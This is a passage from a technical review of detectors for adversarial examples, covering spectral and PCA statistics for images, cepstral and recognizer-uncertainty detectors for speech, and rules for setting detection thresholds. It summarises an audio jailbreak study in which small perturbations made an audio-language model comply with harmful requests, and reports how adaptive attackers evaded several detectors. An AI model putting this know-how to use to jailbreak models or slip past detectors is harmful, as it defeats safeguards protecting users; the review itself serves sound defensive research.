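However, in a standard Fourier transform of 32 pixels, frequency rises until position 16 and then falls. They don't mention reordering the output, and the results are nearly symmetrical around the middle. The two successful bands therefore probably contained the highest frequencies, in which case the experiment supports the high-frequency view. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen, 2026) still cites the mid-frequency claim.

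*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) resolves part of the disagreement. It found that adversarial perturbations for an ordinarily trained classifier have energy spread evenly over all frequencies. The share of energy at high frequencies is far larger in such a perturbation than in a photograph. A detector can therefore look for the perturbation at high frequencies, even though removing those frequencies would leave much of the attack in place.

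The spread of a perturbation across frequencies also depends on the images and the model. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, call it a common misconception that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise, and report large differences between models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-derived images. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while Tiny-ImageNet classifiers were much more vulnerable to low ones. However, Huang, Zhang and Song (2024), in *A Novel Adversarial Example Detection Method Based on Frequency Domain Reconstruction*, based their detector on the observation that most perturbations are high-frequency or superimposed on high-frequency content.

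Adversarial training can push attacks towards low frequencies. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, reports that it makes models more resistant to high-frequency perturbations but more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. This is consistent with the residual filter missing most attacks on the adversarially trained MNIST network. By contrast, the survey reports that successful universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on many different images, are mostly high-frequency.

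Some attackers reduce the number of queries they make to the model by trying low-frequency perturbations first. *RobPI* (2026) describes such a search, which goes through the cosine transform from low to high frequencies. If the search succeeds early, the perturbation contains little high-frequency content, so a score based on high frequencies changes little.

Physical attacks also affect several scales. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) analysed patches and textures that attackers can print on clothing to hide the wearer from a person detector. It used wavelets to divide the patterns into six scales, each twice as coarse as the one before. The patterns had much larger amplitudes than ordinary image patches at the five finest scales, but were similar to them at the coarsest.

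An attack can even reduce high-frequency energy. Reid and colleagues studied attacks hidden in the weights of super-resolution models, which enlarge a picture and fill in missing detail. The enlarged picture looks normal, but a classifier may label a warplane as a truck. Their detector groups waves of similar frequency, regardless of direction, averages the energy in each group, and passes the 256 averages to a classifier made of decision trees.

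When the detector was trained and tested on pictures from the same super-resolution model, its AUROC was 92.6% for SRCNN and 99.7% for both EDSR and SwinIR. When it was trained only on EDSR and SwinIR, it labelled every attacked SRCNN picture as clean. The attacks on EDSR and SwinIR had greatly increased the energy at the highest frequencies, whereas the attack on SRCNN had lowered it at most high frequencies, so the detector had been trained to detect a change in the wrong direction. Adding SRCNN pictures to the training data raised the AUROC for SRCNN from 56.4% to 93.4%, which shows that the spectrum contained evidence of the attack.

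In *DE-FIVE*, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also expect high-frequency energy to fall. Their detector screens images sent to vision-language models. Part of its score is the ratio of high- to low-frequency energy, which they say typically decreases in "adversarially smoothed images". But their formula adds this score to another whose high values indicate an attack, which would make more sense if attacks raised the ratio.

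One way to handle this uncertainty is to combine frequency with other features, as Yang and colleagues do. Nine of their 51 features describe the spectrum. Another way is to test how the model responds to frequency changes. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) removes an image's high frequencies and flags the image if CLIP's internal representation of it changes too much. This response statistic can work even if the image's own spectrum looks ordinary.

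### Variance in the last principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns along which a collection of images varies. The first component is the pattern with the most variation, the next has the most of the remaining variation, and so on until there are as many components as pixel values. In photographs, the first components usually resemble low-frequency waves and the last ones high-frequency waves. Unusually strong last components are therefore a sign of fine grain, as is excess high-frequency energy.

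Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, turned this into a single score:

1. Centre the image by subtracting the average training image.
2. Rotate it, which means replacing the pixel values with coefficients that measure how much of each component the image contains.
3. Divide each coefficient by its standard deviation across the training images.
4. Take the variance of the last coefficients in the list.

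In matrix notation, the first three steps compute Σ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − x̄). Here x̄ is the average training image, the columns of U are the components, and Σ contains the variance of each component. The result is a "whitened" image, whose coefficients each have a standard deviation of 1 across the training images.

In an image of just two neighbouring pixels, the values are usually similar, and the principal components are their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Suppose these have standard deviations of 60 and 2 in the training images. A clean image whose pixels are 20 and 18 above average has coefficients of 26.9 and 1.4, which become 0.45 and 0.7 when divided by their standard deviations. If an attacker raises the brighter pixel by 8 and lowers the other by 8, the first scaled coefficient stays at 0.45 but the second rises to 6.4. Raising both pixels by 8 would leave the second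 unchanged and increase the first only to 0.64.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested FGSM with a step of 10 grey levels and an iterative attack with steps of 1 grey level. They kept only images that the classifier assigned to a randomly chosen wrong class with more than 50% confidence.

| Images | Coefficients used | AUROC, FGSM | AUROC, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | from the 10,000th of 12,288 | 100% | 92.4% |
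| CIFAR-10 | from the 2,500th of 3,072 | 100% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | from the 700th of 784 | 100% | 100% |

For every FGSM image in all three collections, the score was more than ten standard deviations from the clean average. On MNIST it was more than ten billion standard deviations away, a distance due more to the digits than to the attack.

MNIST digits sit in the middle of a blank square, and many pixels near the border are black in nearly every image, so the digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels would allow. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) found that 331 components account for 99% of the variance, which leaves 1% for the other 453. The last components have almost no variance, and step 3 divides by their standard deviations. If a component's standard deviation is 0.001 grey levels, a change of 10 grey levels becomes a coefficient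 of 10,000, which is then squared when the variance is taken.

A re-analysis, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), confirmed that the last MNIST components are concentrated on these border pixels. Typical attacks slightly brighten the pixels, and the detector responds to that change. The paper calls the difference an artefact of MNIST, not an intrinsic property of adversarial examples. Checking whether the border is black would probably catch most of the same attacks, and both methods would also flag an unperturbed scan with a speck of dirt near the edge.

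In the re-analysis, the method was also ineffective on CIFAR-10, in contrast to the AUROCs of 92.8% and 100% above. Differences in the attacks may explain this. An FGSM step of 10 grey levels is large for a colour image, and Harder and colleagues found that attacks are much more difficult to detect when they keep the change small.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector by requiring the perturbed image to have a typical variance. Under this condition, they could not make any MNIST digit adversarial and succeeded with only 8% of CIFAR-10 images. They took this as a sign that evasion was difficult, but warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that attackers had by then circumvented their methods.

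## Statistics for audio

The Fourier transform works on a recording as it does on a row of pixels, so noise level, high-frequency energy and other image statistics have direct counterparts in audio. But clean recordings vary in ways that photographs do not, which limits how informative each statistic is.

### What differs from images

Audio has a much wider dynamic range than images. The largest value in a 16-bit recording is about 32,768 times the smallest step, or 90 dB, compared with 255 times, or 48 dB, for a greyscale image. Speech uses much of this range within a second. A vowel may reach 10,000 while the pause after it stays below 20, so a perturbation of ±100 is 1% of the vowel's peak but more than five times as large as anything in the pause.

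Pauses are therefore a natural place to look for a perturbation. If a quiet room leaves noise with an RMS of 20 in the pauses and an attacker adds independent changes with an RMS of 80, the total is √(20² + 80²), or about 82, a rise of 12 dB. In a café where the pauses already have an RMS of 300, the same attack raises it to about 310, or by 0.3 dB. This statistic also can't be computed for a recording without pauses.

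Attackers can also avoid the pauses by using masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in time and frequency. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, attacked seven speech recognizers with Carlini and Wagner's method and with a version that hides the perturbation under louder sounds. The hidden perturbation had a higher peak on all seven, by 0.7 to 17 dB. But on five, its segmental SNR was slightly higher than the ordinary attack's, as one would expect if the attack had moved the perturbation out of the quiet stretches. A statistic that measures only the pauses could miss this perturbation despite its higher peak.

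Microphones add hiss, rooms add echoes, and a telephone line may remove everything above 4 kHz. Codecs such as MP3 and Opus compress sound by discarding detail that a listener is unlikely to notice. They rely partly on masking, so their errors fall in the same parts of the sound as a masked perturbation.

Background noise can be far stronger than an attack. Pizarro and colleagues added room echoes and everyday sounds to copies of their clean recordings. The average segmental SNR of these noisy copies was between −4 and 5 dB, depending on the recordings, compared with 15 to 32 dB for recordings altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack. For every recognizer, the noisy copies had an average SNR at least 12 dB lower than the attacked recordings.

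### Spectrograms and cepstral coefficients

Overall loudness tells a detector little, so most audio statistics describe how the energy is distributed over frequencies. The usual calculation has five steps, and the later ones are optional:

1. Cut the recording into short overlapping frames. With 16,000 audio samples a second, a frame of 32 milliseconds contains 512 of them. A new frame typically starts every 16 milliseconds.
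2. Apply a Fourier transform to each frame and keep the energy at each frequency. For this frame length, the frequencies are 31.25 Hz apart and run from 0 to 8,000 Hz. The result, with one column per frame, is a spectrogram.
3. Add up the energies in bands. Mel bands imitate the ear, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones.
4. Take the logarithm of each band's energy.
5. Apply a discrete cosine transform to the list of logarithms and keep the first 20 or so results. These are the cepstral coefficients.

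The first cepstral coefficient after the constant term measures the spectrum's tilt, which is how much stronger the low bands are than the high ones. Later coefficients describe finer variations across the bands.

Spectral flatness reduces the spectrum to one number, the geometric mean of the energies divided by their arithmetic mean. It equals 1 if every frequency has the same energy, as white noise does on average, and is close to 0 if a few frequencies dominate. WADA-SNR, a method for estimating noise in speech, also compares these two means, but uses the magnitudes of the audio samples instead of the energies.

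As an example, take four bands with energies of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, from lowest to highest. A perturbation that adds 9 to each band raises the total energy by only 3%, but it changes all three of these statistics a great deal:

| Statistic | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of energy in the upper two bands | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Spectral flatness | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| First cepstral coefficient (base-10 logarithms) | 3.15 | 2.14 |

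The statistics change because the perturbation multiplies the energy of the weakest band by ten and barely affects the strongest. Microphone hiss would have the same effect, as would a long "s", which has most of its energy at high frequencies.

### Where the perturbation lies

How well such statistics work depends on where the energy of the perturbation lies. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) studied this for short voice commands such as "yes" and "no" in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*. Their attack searched for a perturbation by trial and selection, without using the model's gradient. Their detector processed each recording in six ways, including four kinds of compression, and flagged it if at least two of them changed the recognized word. It caught 91.2% of the attacks with a precision of 93.5%, which implies a false positive rate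 of about 6%.

Rajaratnam and colleagues then compared the average frequency of each attacked recording with that of its clean original. The attacks they detected had raised the average frequency by a mean of 1,176 Hz, and the ones they missed by 988 Hz. They concluded that the missed perturbations lay at lower frequencies, closer to those of speech, where an attack is difficult to disrupt without distorting the words.

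The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the groups' standard deviations of 590 and 464 Hz. If both groups were normally distributed, a randomly chosen detected attack would have a larger shift than a randomly chosen missed one only about 60% of the time. Frequency therefore explains only part of why the detector missed some attacks.

A shift of about 1,000 Hz in either group suggests that average frequency could serve as an input statistic. But without the clean original, a detector could mistake an ordinary difference between words, such as the hiss at the end of "yes" that "no" lacks, for an attack. The attacks hardest to detect from high-frequency energy are also, on average, the ones the six-way detector tended to miss, so combining the two might help less than hoped.

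### Audio-language models

Researchers have measured perturbations much more closely for audio-language models, which take spoken input and reply in text or speech. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines perturbations that lead one such model, Qwen2-Audio, to comply with harmful spoken requests. The perturbations changed no audio sample by more than 1% of full scale, about 328 in 16-bit units. Over 520 requests, they raised the share of replies that an automated judge counted as harmful from 0.8% to 76.7%.

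The table shows the share of the perturbations' energy in each of eight mel-spaced bands. The last column divides each share by the width of its band.

| Band in Hz | Share of energy | Share per 1,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 0–344 | 10.0% | 29% |
| 382–725 | 8.9% | 26% |
| 764–1,117 | 7.2% | 20% |
| 1,162–1,656 | 10.1% | 20% |
| 1,722–2,455 | 10.5% | 14% |
| 2,554–3,640 | 14.6% | 13% |
| 3,786–5,396 | 14.7% | 9% |
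| 5,613–8,000 | 24.2% | 10% |

The top band has the most perturbation energy mainly because it is the widest. Per hertz, the perturbation was nearly three times as strong in the lowest band as in the highest. High frequencies can still be the best place to look for it, as with photographs, because the energy of clean speech usually falls much more steeply with frequency than the perturbation's does.

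Removing any one of the eight bands from the perturbation reduced the attack's success rate from 76.7% to between 5% and 29%, so its success did not depend on one band alone. Chen and colleagues found that a band's share of the energy predicted most of its apparent importance, and that the ranking changed when they divided the spectrum differently. They cite a 2025 study by Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, which suggests that a broad region from 1 to 8 kHz matters for attacks that work on many recordings. The table is consistent with this, since roughly three-quarters of the energy lies above 1 kHz.

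Chen and colleagues also tested two input statistics as detectors, the ratio of high-frequency energy and spectral flatness, using 50 requests. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on 80 log-energies from a mel spectrogram. For the second column of results, they replaced the clean recordings with ones that had added noise (at an SNR of 15 or 25 dB) or MP3 or Opus compression.

| Detector | AUROC against clean speech | AUROC against noisy or compressed speech |
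|---|---|---|
| High-frequency energy ratio | 92% | 64% |
| Spectral flatness | 100% | 57% |
| Logistic regression on 80 energies | 100% | 99.9% |

Flatness separated the attacks from clean speech perfectly, but was close to chance once the unattacked recordings contained ordinary noise or compression errors. The clean recordings also all came from the same synthetic voice, with no room or microphone noise, so their scores probably varied far less than those of real speakers would.

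The logistic regression almost never misclassified noise or compression as the attack. The spectrum therefore contains information that distinguishes this attack from ordinary distortion and that is lost in either single number. However, the regression was trained on examples of this attack, and these results do not show how well it would detect a different one.

### Detectors that use cepstral features

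Cepstral coefficients keep more of the spectrum than a single ratio does. *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition* (2019) trained a convolutional neural network on them to separate clean recordings from attacked ones. The study used two sets of attacks. The first used DeepSpeech's gradient to alter sentences from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech. The second targeted a recognizer of short commands without using its gradient. The network was accurate on attacks like those in its training data, but its performance "degrades dramatically" on unknown attacks.

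*Deep Learning Based Adversarial Examples Detection for Speech Recognition* (Petersen, Lassen and Schiøler, 2019), a master's thesis at Aalborg University, used the same two sets to compare five kinds of input to a similar network. One was a plain spectrogram. The other four were cepstral coefficients calculated from mel bands, from gammatone bands (another model of the ear), and from inverted versions of each, which are narrow at high frequencies and wide at low ones.

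The inverted bands generally gave the highest accuracy. This fits the examples above, since narrow bands describe the high frequencies in more detail, and a broadband perturbation stands out most where speech is weak. In the thesis's tests on recordings with added noise, the network performed better when its training data included a wider range of noise types.

*Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022) extends the comparison to bands of equal width. It cuts recordings into blocks of 31 frames, or about half a second, and computes 20 coefficients for each frame. It also uses a voice activity detector to separate speech from pauses, then joins the pieces of each kind and tests the two kinds separately to measure how much each contributes to detection.

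These methods take their features from the recording alone, but they are not simple statistical detectors. They compute 620 numbers for each half-second block, and in the two 2019 studies a neural network classifies them. Nobody could set a threshold by looking at a few clean recordings, or easily explain why the detector flagged a recording.

There is less evidence for plain input statistics in audio than in images. Researchers tested Benford's law and the principal-component score on three image collections each. The results above for spectral flatness and the high-frequency ratio come from 50 requests, one attack and one synthetic voice. The example of noise in pauses is a calculation, not an experiment. Estimating how often such detectors raise false alarms would require tests on real speakers with several microphones and codecs.

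### How much noise changes the answer

Researchers have tested response statistics for audio on more attacks and recognizers. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajaratnam and Kalita, 2018) measures how much random noise it takes to change the recognized word. The method adds noise with values between −50 and 50, then −100 and 100, and so on, until the recognizer gives a different word. A low final level suggests an attack, because noise usually disrupts an adversarial perturbation more easily than it disrupts a spoken word. On 856 attacked and 900 clean commands, this score alone caught 93.1% of the attacks with 89.8% precision, which implies a false positive rate of about 10%.

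Rajaratnam and Kalita also confined the noise to one frequency band at a time. Noise below 2,000 Hz worked about as well as unfiltered noise, but noise between 6,000 and 8,000 Hz raised the implied false positive rate to about 19%. Decision trees that combined all five scores had a precision of 91.8% and a true positive rate of 93.5%, and wrongly flagged about 8% of clean commands. The gain over a single score was small, and the method may have to run the recognizer many times per recording. They did not test an attacker who knows about the detector, and warned that such an attacker might get past the combined version.

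### Whether the beginning agrees with the whole

Longer recordings allow a different test. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) transcribed the first part of a recording separately and compared the result with the beginning of the full transcript. In clean speech the two should nearly match, because the words in the first part depend little on what follows. An attack that computes its perturbation for the whole recording may not work on a fragment. For example, the full transcript of an attacked recording might begin "open the front", while the transcript of the fragment begins "please call my". The score is the word error rate between the two, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the length of the reference text.

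Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, the method's AUROC was 93.0% for audiobook recordings and 93.6% for Common Voice. The method also detected all the tested examples of commands hidden in songs. It needs a recording long enough to divide, so it suits sentences better than one-word commands.

Yang and colleagues reported that the aware attackers they tried could not evade the test. But according to *WaveGuard*, attacks in a later re-evaluation fooled the detector every time while adding very little to the perturbation, and the re-evaluation found that the original tests against aware attackers had been incomplete.

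### Whether the transcript survives a transformation

*WaveGuard* itself applies the idea behind feature squeezing to speech. It transforms the recording, transcribes both versions and flags the input if the transcripts differ by too many characters. Three of its five transformations are simple: reducing the number of audio samples per second and restoring it, rounding each value to 6 bits, and weakening very low and very high frequencies. The fourth converts the recording to a mel spectrogram and back, with an estimated phase. The fifth is linear predictive coding, which models each audio sample x(n) as a weighted sum of the previous ones:

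x(n) = a₁x(n − 1) + a₂x(n − 2) + … + aₚx(n − p) + e(n)

The weights a₁ to aₚ describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract, and *WaveGuard* uses 20 of them. The remainder e(n) is a residual, the quantity that the steganalysis detectors measure in images. *WaveGuard* discards e(n) and rebuilds the speech with random noise in its place, which may remove much of a weak perturbation.

On 100 recordings, every transformation had an AUROC of at least 99% against Carlini and Wagner's attack and 100% against an attack that uses masking. Against an attack designed to survive playback in a room, the AUROC ranged from 93% to 100%. A universal perturbation, which works on almost any recording, was the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 91% to 97%.

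Attackers who knew about the detector defeated the three simple transformations, reducing the AUROC to 45% or less with average peak changes of 92 to 342 in 16-bit units. The AUROC stayed at 97% for the mel version and 94% for the predictive-coding version, even when attackers could make audible changes of up to 500. To defeat these two, attackers needed average peak changes of 2,461 and 2,167, about a sixth of the recording's peak.

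### How uncertain the recognizer is

*DistriBlock* runs the recognizer only once. At each moment, the recognizer assigns a probability to every token, a unit such as a letter or part of a word. Pizarro and colleagues expected attacks to make the recognizer less certain. They calculated six quantities at each moment, including the entropy of the probabilities and how much the probabilities change from one moment to the next. They combined each quantity over time in four ways, which gave 24 scores.

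One of the best and simplest scores was the median probability over all tokens at each moment, averaged over the recording. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the median is 0.01, whereas a less certain recognizer that gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has a median of 0.25. The detector fits a bell curve to the scores of clean recordings and flags new scores that are unlikely under that curve, so it needs no examples of attacks.

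Pizarro and colleagues ran noise flooding and the temporal test on the same data as their own method, so the three can be compared. The table gives the average AUROC over seven recognizers for English, German, Italian and Mandarin. The attacks in the first three rows produce a phrase the attacker chose, while the others only make the transcript wrong. The Kenansville attack removes parts of the sound instead of adding to it.

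| Attack | Unattacked recordings | Noise flooding | Temporal test | *DistriBlock*, one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | clean | 89.6% | 95.3% | 98.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | noisy | 94.8% | 93.3% | 97.0% |
| Attack using masking | clean | 90.2% | 95.9% | 99.0% |
| PGD | clean | 79.6% | 74.3% | 86.6% |
| Trial and selection | clean | 59.4% | 55.0% | 59.7% |
| Kenansville | clean | 81.6% | 78.3% | 89.8% |

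Background noise reduced the AUROC of *DistriBlock* by only about two percentage points. Noise and compression reduced the performance of spectral flatness from perfect separation to near chance. The experiments used different attacks and models, but they suggest that ordinary noise interferes less with detectors based on a recognizer's uncertainty than with those based on the shape of the spectrum.

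All three methods did much worse when the attacker wanted any wrong transcript. At the thresholds Pizarro and colleagues chose for these attacks, each method flagged between 44% and 52% of clean recordings on average. The trial-and-selection attack was the hardest to detect, possibly because it changed relatively few words. Noise flooding had done well against the same type of attack in 2018, but on single commands instead of sentences.

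An attacker who knew about *DistriBlock* could evade it. The one-score detector's accuracy fell to 45%, slightly worse than guessing, on equal numbers of clean and attacked recordings. But these attacks were much noisier, with an average segmental SNR between −12 and 4 dB, compared with 15 to 32 dB for the earlier attacks. Less noisy versions mostly failed to evade the detector.

Pizarro and colleagues caught the noisier attacks with a second test, which compares a recording's transcripts before and after removing noise. It distinguished attacks from clean recordings with about 92% accuracy and from noisy recordings with about 90%.

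## Setting the threshold for one input and for a batch

AUROC lets researchers compare scores without choosing a threshold, but a deployed detector needs one. Some rules for setting the threshold need only clean inputs, while others also need examples of attacks.

### Thresholds from clean inputs

The strictest rule sets the threshold at the highest score in a collection of clean inputs. The 2018 residual filter for MNIST used the highest score among 50,000 clean digits. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025) do almost the same in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*. Their response statistic measures how much an ordinary classifier disagrees with one retrained on compressed images. They chose a threshold that all clean images passed, added a margin, and checked that it still gave good results on perturbed images.

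Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas used a threshold of 5 for CIFAR-10, 8.3 for CIFAR-100 and 8.7 for photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, so each collection needed its own value. The detector caught between 97.0% and 100% of the images from each of seven attacks and raised no false alarms. However, they appear to have set the threshold on the same clean images they used for testing. If so, their rule for setting it guaranteed that there would be no false alarms.

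Under this rule, a single unusual clean image can set the threshold too high. In the invented table of ten clean and ten perturbed scores near the start, the highest clean score is 4.4, and half of the perturbed images exceed it. If the clean collection also contained a grainy night photograph with a score of 7, the threshold would rise to 7 and the detector would miss all ten attacks. Collecting more clean images can raise the threshold but never lower it.

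A quantile rule sets the threshold so that a fixed share of clean inputs exceeds it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses this rule in SAEgis, a detector that screens images sent to a vision-language model. A sparse autoencoder, a small added network, describes the model's internal activity with 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at once. SAEgis counts how many of 256 attack-related features an image activates. The threshold is the count that 2% of 100 clean images exceed.

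The third clean-only rule assumes a bell curve and puts the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) uses two standard deviations, without adding the mean, for X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. Its score is the change in the model's prediction when random noise is added to the image, so leaving out the mean is reasonable if noise raises clean predictions as often as it lowers them. Most input statistics need the mean, because even a clean image has some noise and some high-frequency energy. For the ten invented clean scores, a threshold of two standard deviations without the mean, about 2.1, would flag six of the ten.

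On average, the radiology detector caught 94.8% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3.0%, but the false positive rate ranged from 0.9% to 5.9% across combinations of attack, model and image type. These results exclude failed attacks and images that the model misclassified before any attack. On chest X-rays, the detector caught an average of 99.1% of attacks on one model. It caught 86.1% in another test of that model, which included the failed attacks and misclassified images and used a hand-picked threshold.

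In a bell curve, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, which is close to the 3.0% average. Skewed scores can differ much more from the bell curve's figures, especially with a strict threshold. In an exponential distribution, where low scores are common and high ones become steadily rarer, 5.0% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. At three standard deviations the share is 1.8%, compared with 0.13% for a bell curve. Setting the threshold at a quantile doesn't require assuming a shape for the distribution, but it needs enough clean inputs that some fall in the tail.

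For the bell curve in *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues instead set a limit on how improbable a score may be, and suggest choosing the limit on clean recordings so that it produces few false positives. Because the rule uses a score's probability rather than its size, it can flag unusually low scores as well as high ones.

### Thresholds that use attack samples

A researcher who has labelled clean and perturbed inputs can choose the threshold that classifies the most of them correctly. *WaveGuard* does this on a separate set of 50 clean and attacked recordings. The resulting thresholds gave an accuracy of 95% to 100% for the three attacks designed to produce a chosen phrase, and 83% to 92% for the universal perturbation.

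Accuracy is a poor guide when one type of error matters more than the other. For the invented scores, thresholds of 2.8, 3.2 and 3.7 are all 80% accurate, although their false positive rates are 30%, 20% and 10%. The best threshold also depends on what share of the inputs are perturbed. If there were 99 clean images for every perturbed one, a threshold of 4.5 would be the most accurate, at 99.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

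Rajaratnam and Kalita instead choose thresholds that maximize information gain, which is how much the detector's output reduces uncertainty about whether the input is perturbed. They set the thresholds for noise flooding on 816 attacked and 900 clean voice commands. For the invented scores of ten clean and ten perturbed images, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit, the entropy of an even split. With a threshold of 4.5, the five flagged images are all perturbed, so their entropy is zero. Five of the other 15 images are perturbed, so the entropy of that group is 0.92 bits. The average over all 20 images is 0.69 bits, which is a gain of 0.31 bits from the initial 1 bit. A threshold of 3.2 classifies one more image correctly but gives a gain of only 0.28 bits.

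A defender can also set a minimum true positive rate and accept whatever false positive rate results. The table shows the outcome of each rule on the invented scores. The quantile rule permits a false positive rate of 10%.

| Rule | Attack samples needed | Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest clean score | no | 4.4 | 50% | 0% |
| Clean quantile | no | 3.6 | 70% | 10% |
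| Mean plus two standard deviations | no | 4.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Highest accuracy | yes | 2.8, 3.2 or 3.7 | 90%, 80% or 70% | 30%, 20% or 10% |
| Maximum information gain | yes | 4.5 | 50% | 0% |
| At least 90% detection | yes | 2.8 | 90% | 30% |

When the scores of clean and adversarial inputs overlap heavily, no rule can give both many detections and few false alarms. In *DistriBlock*'s tests on attacks that only spoil the transcript, the chosen thresholds flagged about half of the clean recordings.

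### When the attack changes

A threshold fitted to a strong attack can be useless against a weaker one. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold using attacks that all score above 10. Any value from 4.4 to 10 separates them perfectly from the ten invented clean scores, and a program might set the threshold at the midpoint, 7.2. That threshold would miss every perturbed image in the invented table, where the highest score is 6.5. A threshold of 4.4, set from the clean scores alone, would catch half of them.

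A threshold set on clean inputs keeps its false positive rate when the attack changes, but its true positive rate can fall. On one collection of photographs, the single-layer version of SAEgis detected 95% of the images from a recent attack when its features were selected using that attack. When they were selected using an older attack, it detected only 35%, with about three false positives among 100 clean images. Adding features from two other layers of the model raised the true positive rate to 99%.

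Attack samples can influence a detector even if the threshold comes from clean inputs alone. SAEgis used 100 attacked images to choose its features, although as few as ten gave fairly good results. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska found a suitable noise level for the radiology detector by testing it against attacks. The best level was 1% of the pixel range for DeepFool and 2% to 5% for FGSM and PGD, depending on the model and the type of image.

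A change in the clean inputs is more serious because it can alter both error rates. When SAEgis applied features and a threshold from everyday photographs to medical images, it caught 92% of the images altered by the older attack, with a precision of 69.1%. With 100 clean and 100 attacked test images, this implies that it flagged about 41 clean ones, although its threshold was meant to allow two. With features chosen for a newer attack, it flagged about one of the same clean images but caught 66% of the attacked ones.

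### Confidence in a low false positive rate

A detector that flags none of its clean test inputs may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n independent clean inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a detector raises no false alarms on 10,000 clean images, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 0.03%. At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time. At a rate of 0.03%, a service that receives a million clean images a day would get about 300 false alarms.

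The bound rises with each false alarm in the test:

| False alarms in 10,000 clean images | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.105% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.170% |

The formula also works when the threshold is the highest of n clean scores, provided the researcher has not adjusted the rest of the detector to those inputs. The bound is 0.006% for the residual filter, tested on 50,000 digits, and 0.03% for the CIFAR-10 detector of Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, tested on 10,000 images. Neither result proves that the false-positive rate is zero, and the bounds apply only to more images of the same kind.

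A small test gives much weaker evidence of a low false positive rate than a large one. *WaveGuard* reached 100% accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack with three of its transformations, tested on 100 attacked recordings and their 100 originals. Even with no false alarms on those originals, the false positive rate could still be as high as 3%.

Independence between inputs also matters. Ten thousand frames from ten videos contain far less information than ten thousand unrelated photographs, because neighbouring frames have nearly the same noise, texture and compression. A detector that passes one frame will probably pass the next.

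### Ranking a new score among clean ones

Instead of comparing a new score with a threshold, a detector can rank it among the scores of n clean inputs and calculate a p-value:

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few clean inputs score as high as the one being tested. Among the ten invented clean scores, only 4.4 is at least as high as 3.8, so an image that scores 3.8 has a p-value of 2 ÷ 11, or 18%. An image that scores 4.6 has a p-value of 1 ÷ 11, or 9%.

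This is called a conformal p-value. If a new clean image comes from the same source as the n old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks in the top 1% is therefore at most 1%, whatever the shape of the score distribution, so flagging inputs with a p-value of 1% or less gives a false positive rate of at most 1% on average.

With n clean inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a strict limit needs many clean inputs. Ten clean inputs cannot produce a p-value below 9%. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 clean inputs, and a limit of 0.01% needs at least 9,999.

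The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of clean inputs, so the false-alarm rate for a particular set can be higher. With 100 images, the 2% quantile used by SAEgis falls at about the third-highest score. A new clean image would exceed that score with a probability of about 3 ÷ 101, or 3% rather than 2%. For 95% of possible sets of 100 images, the actual false-alarm rate would lie between about 0.6% and 7%. With 10,000 images, that range would narrow to between about 1.7% and 2.3%.

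The guarantee doesn't hold if new inputs come from a different source than the clean images, no matter how many clean images are used. It requires a new clean image's score to be equally likely to take any rank among the old clean scores, which was no longer true when the medical images replaced everyday photographs. Compression can cause the same problem by shifting the scores of clean images.

A p-value of 1% means that 1% of clean inputs score at least as high as this one. It doesn't mean that the input has a 99% chance of being an attack, because that chance also depends on how common attacks are.

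### Rare attacks and false alarms

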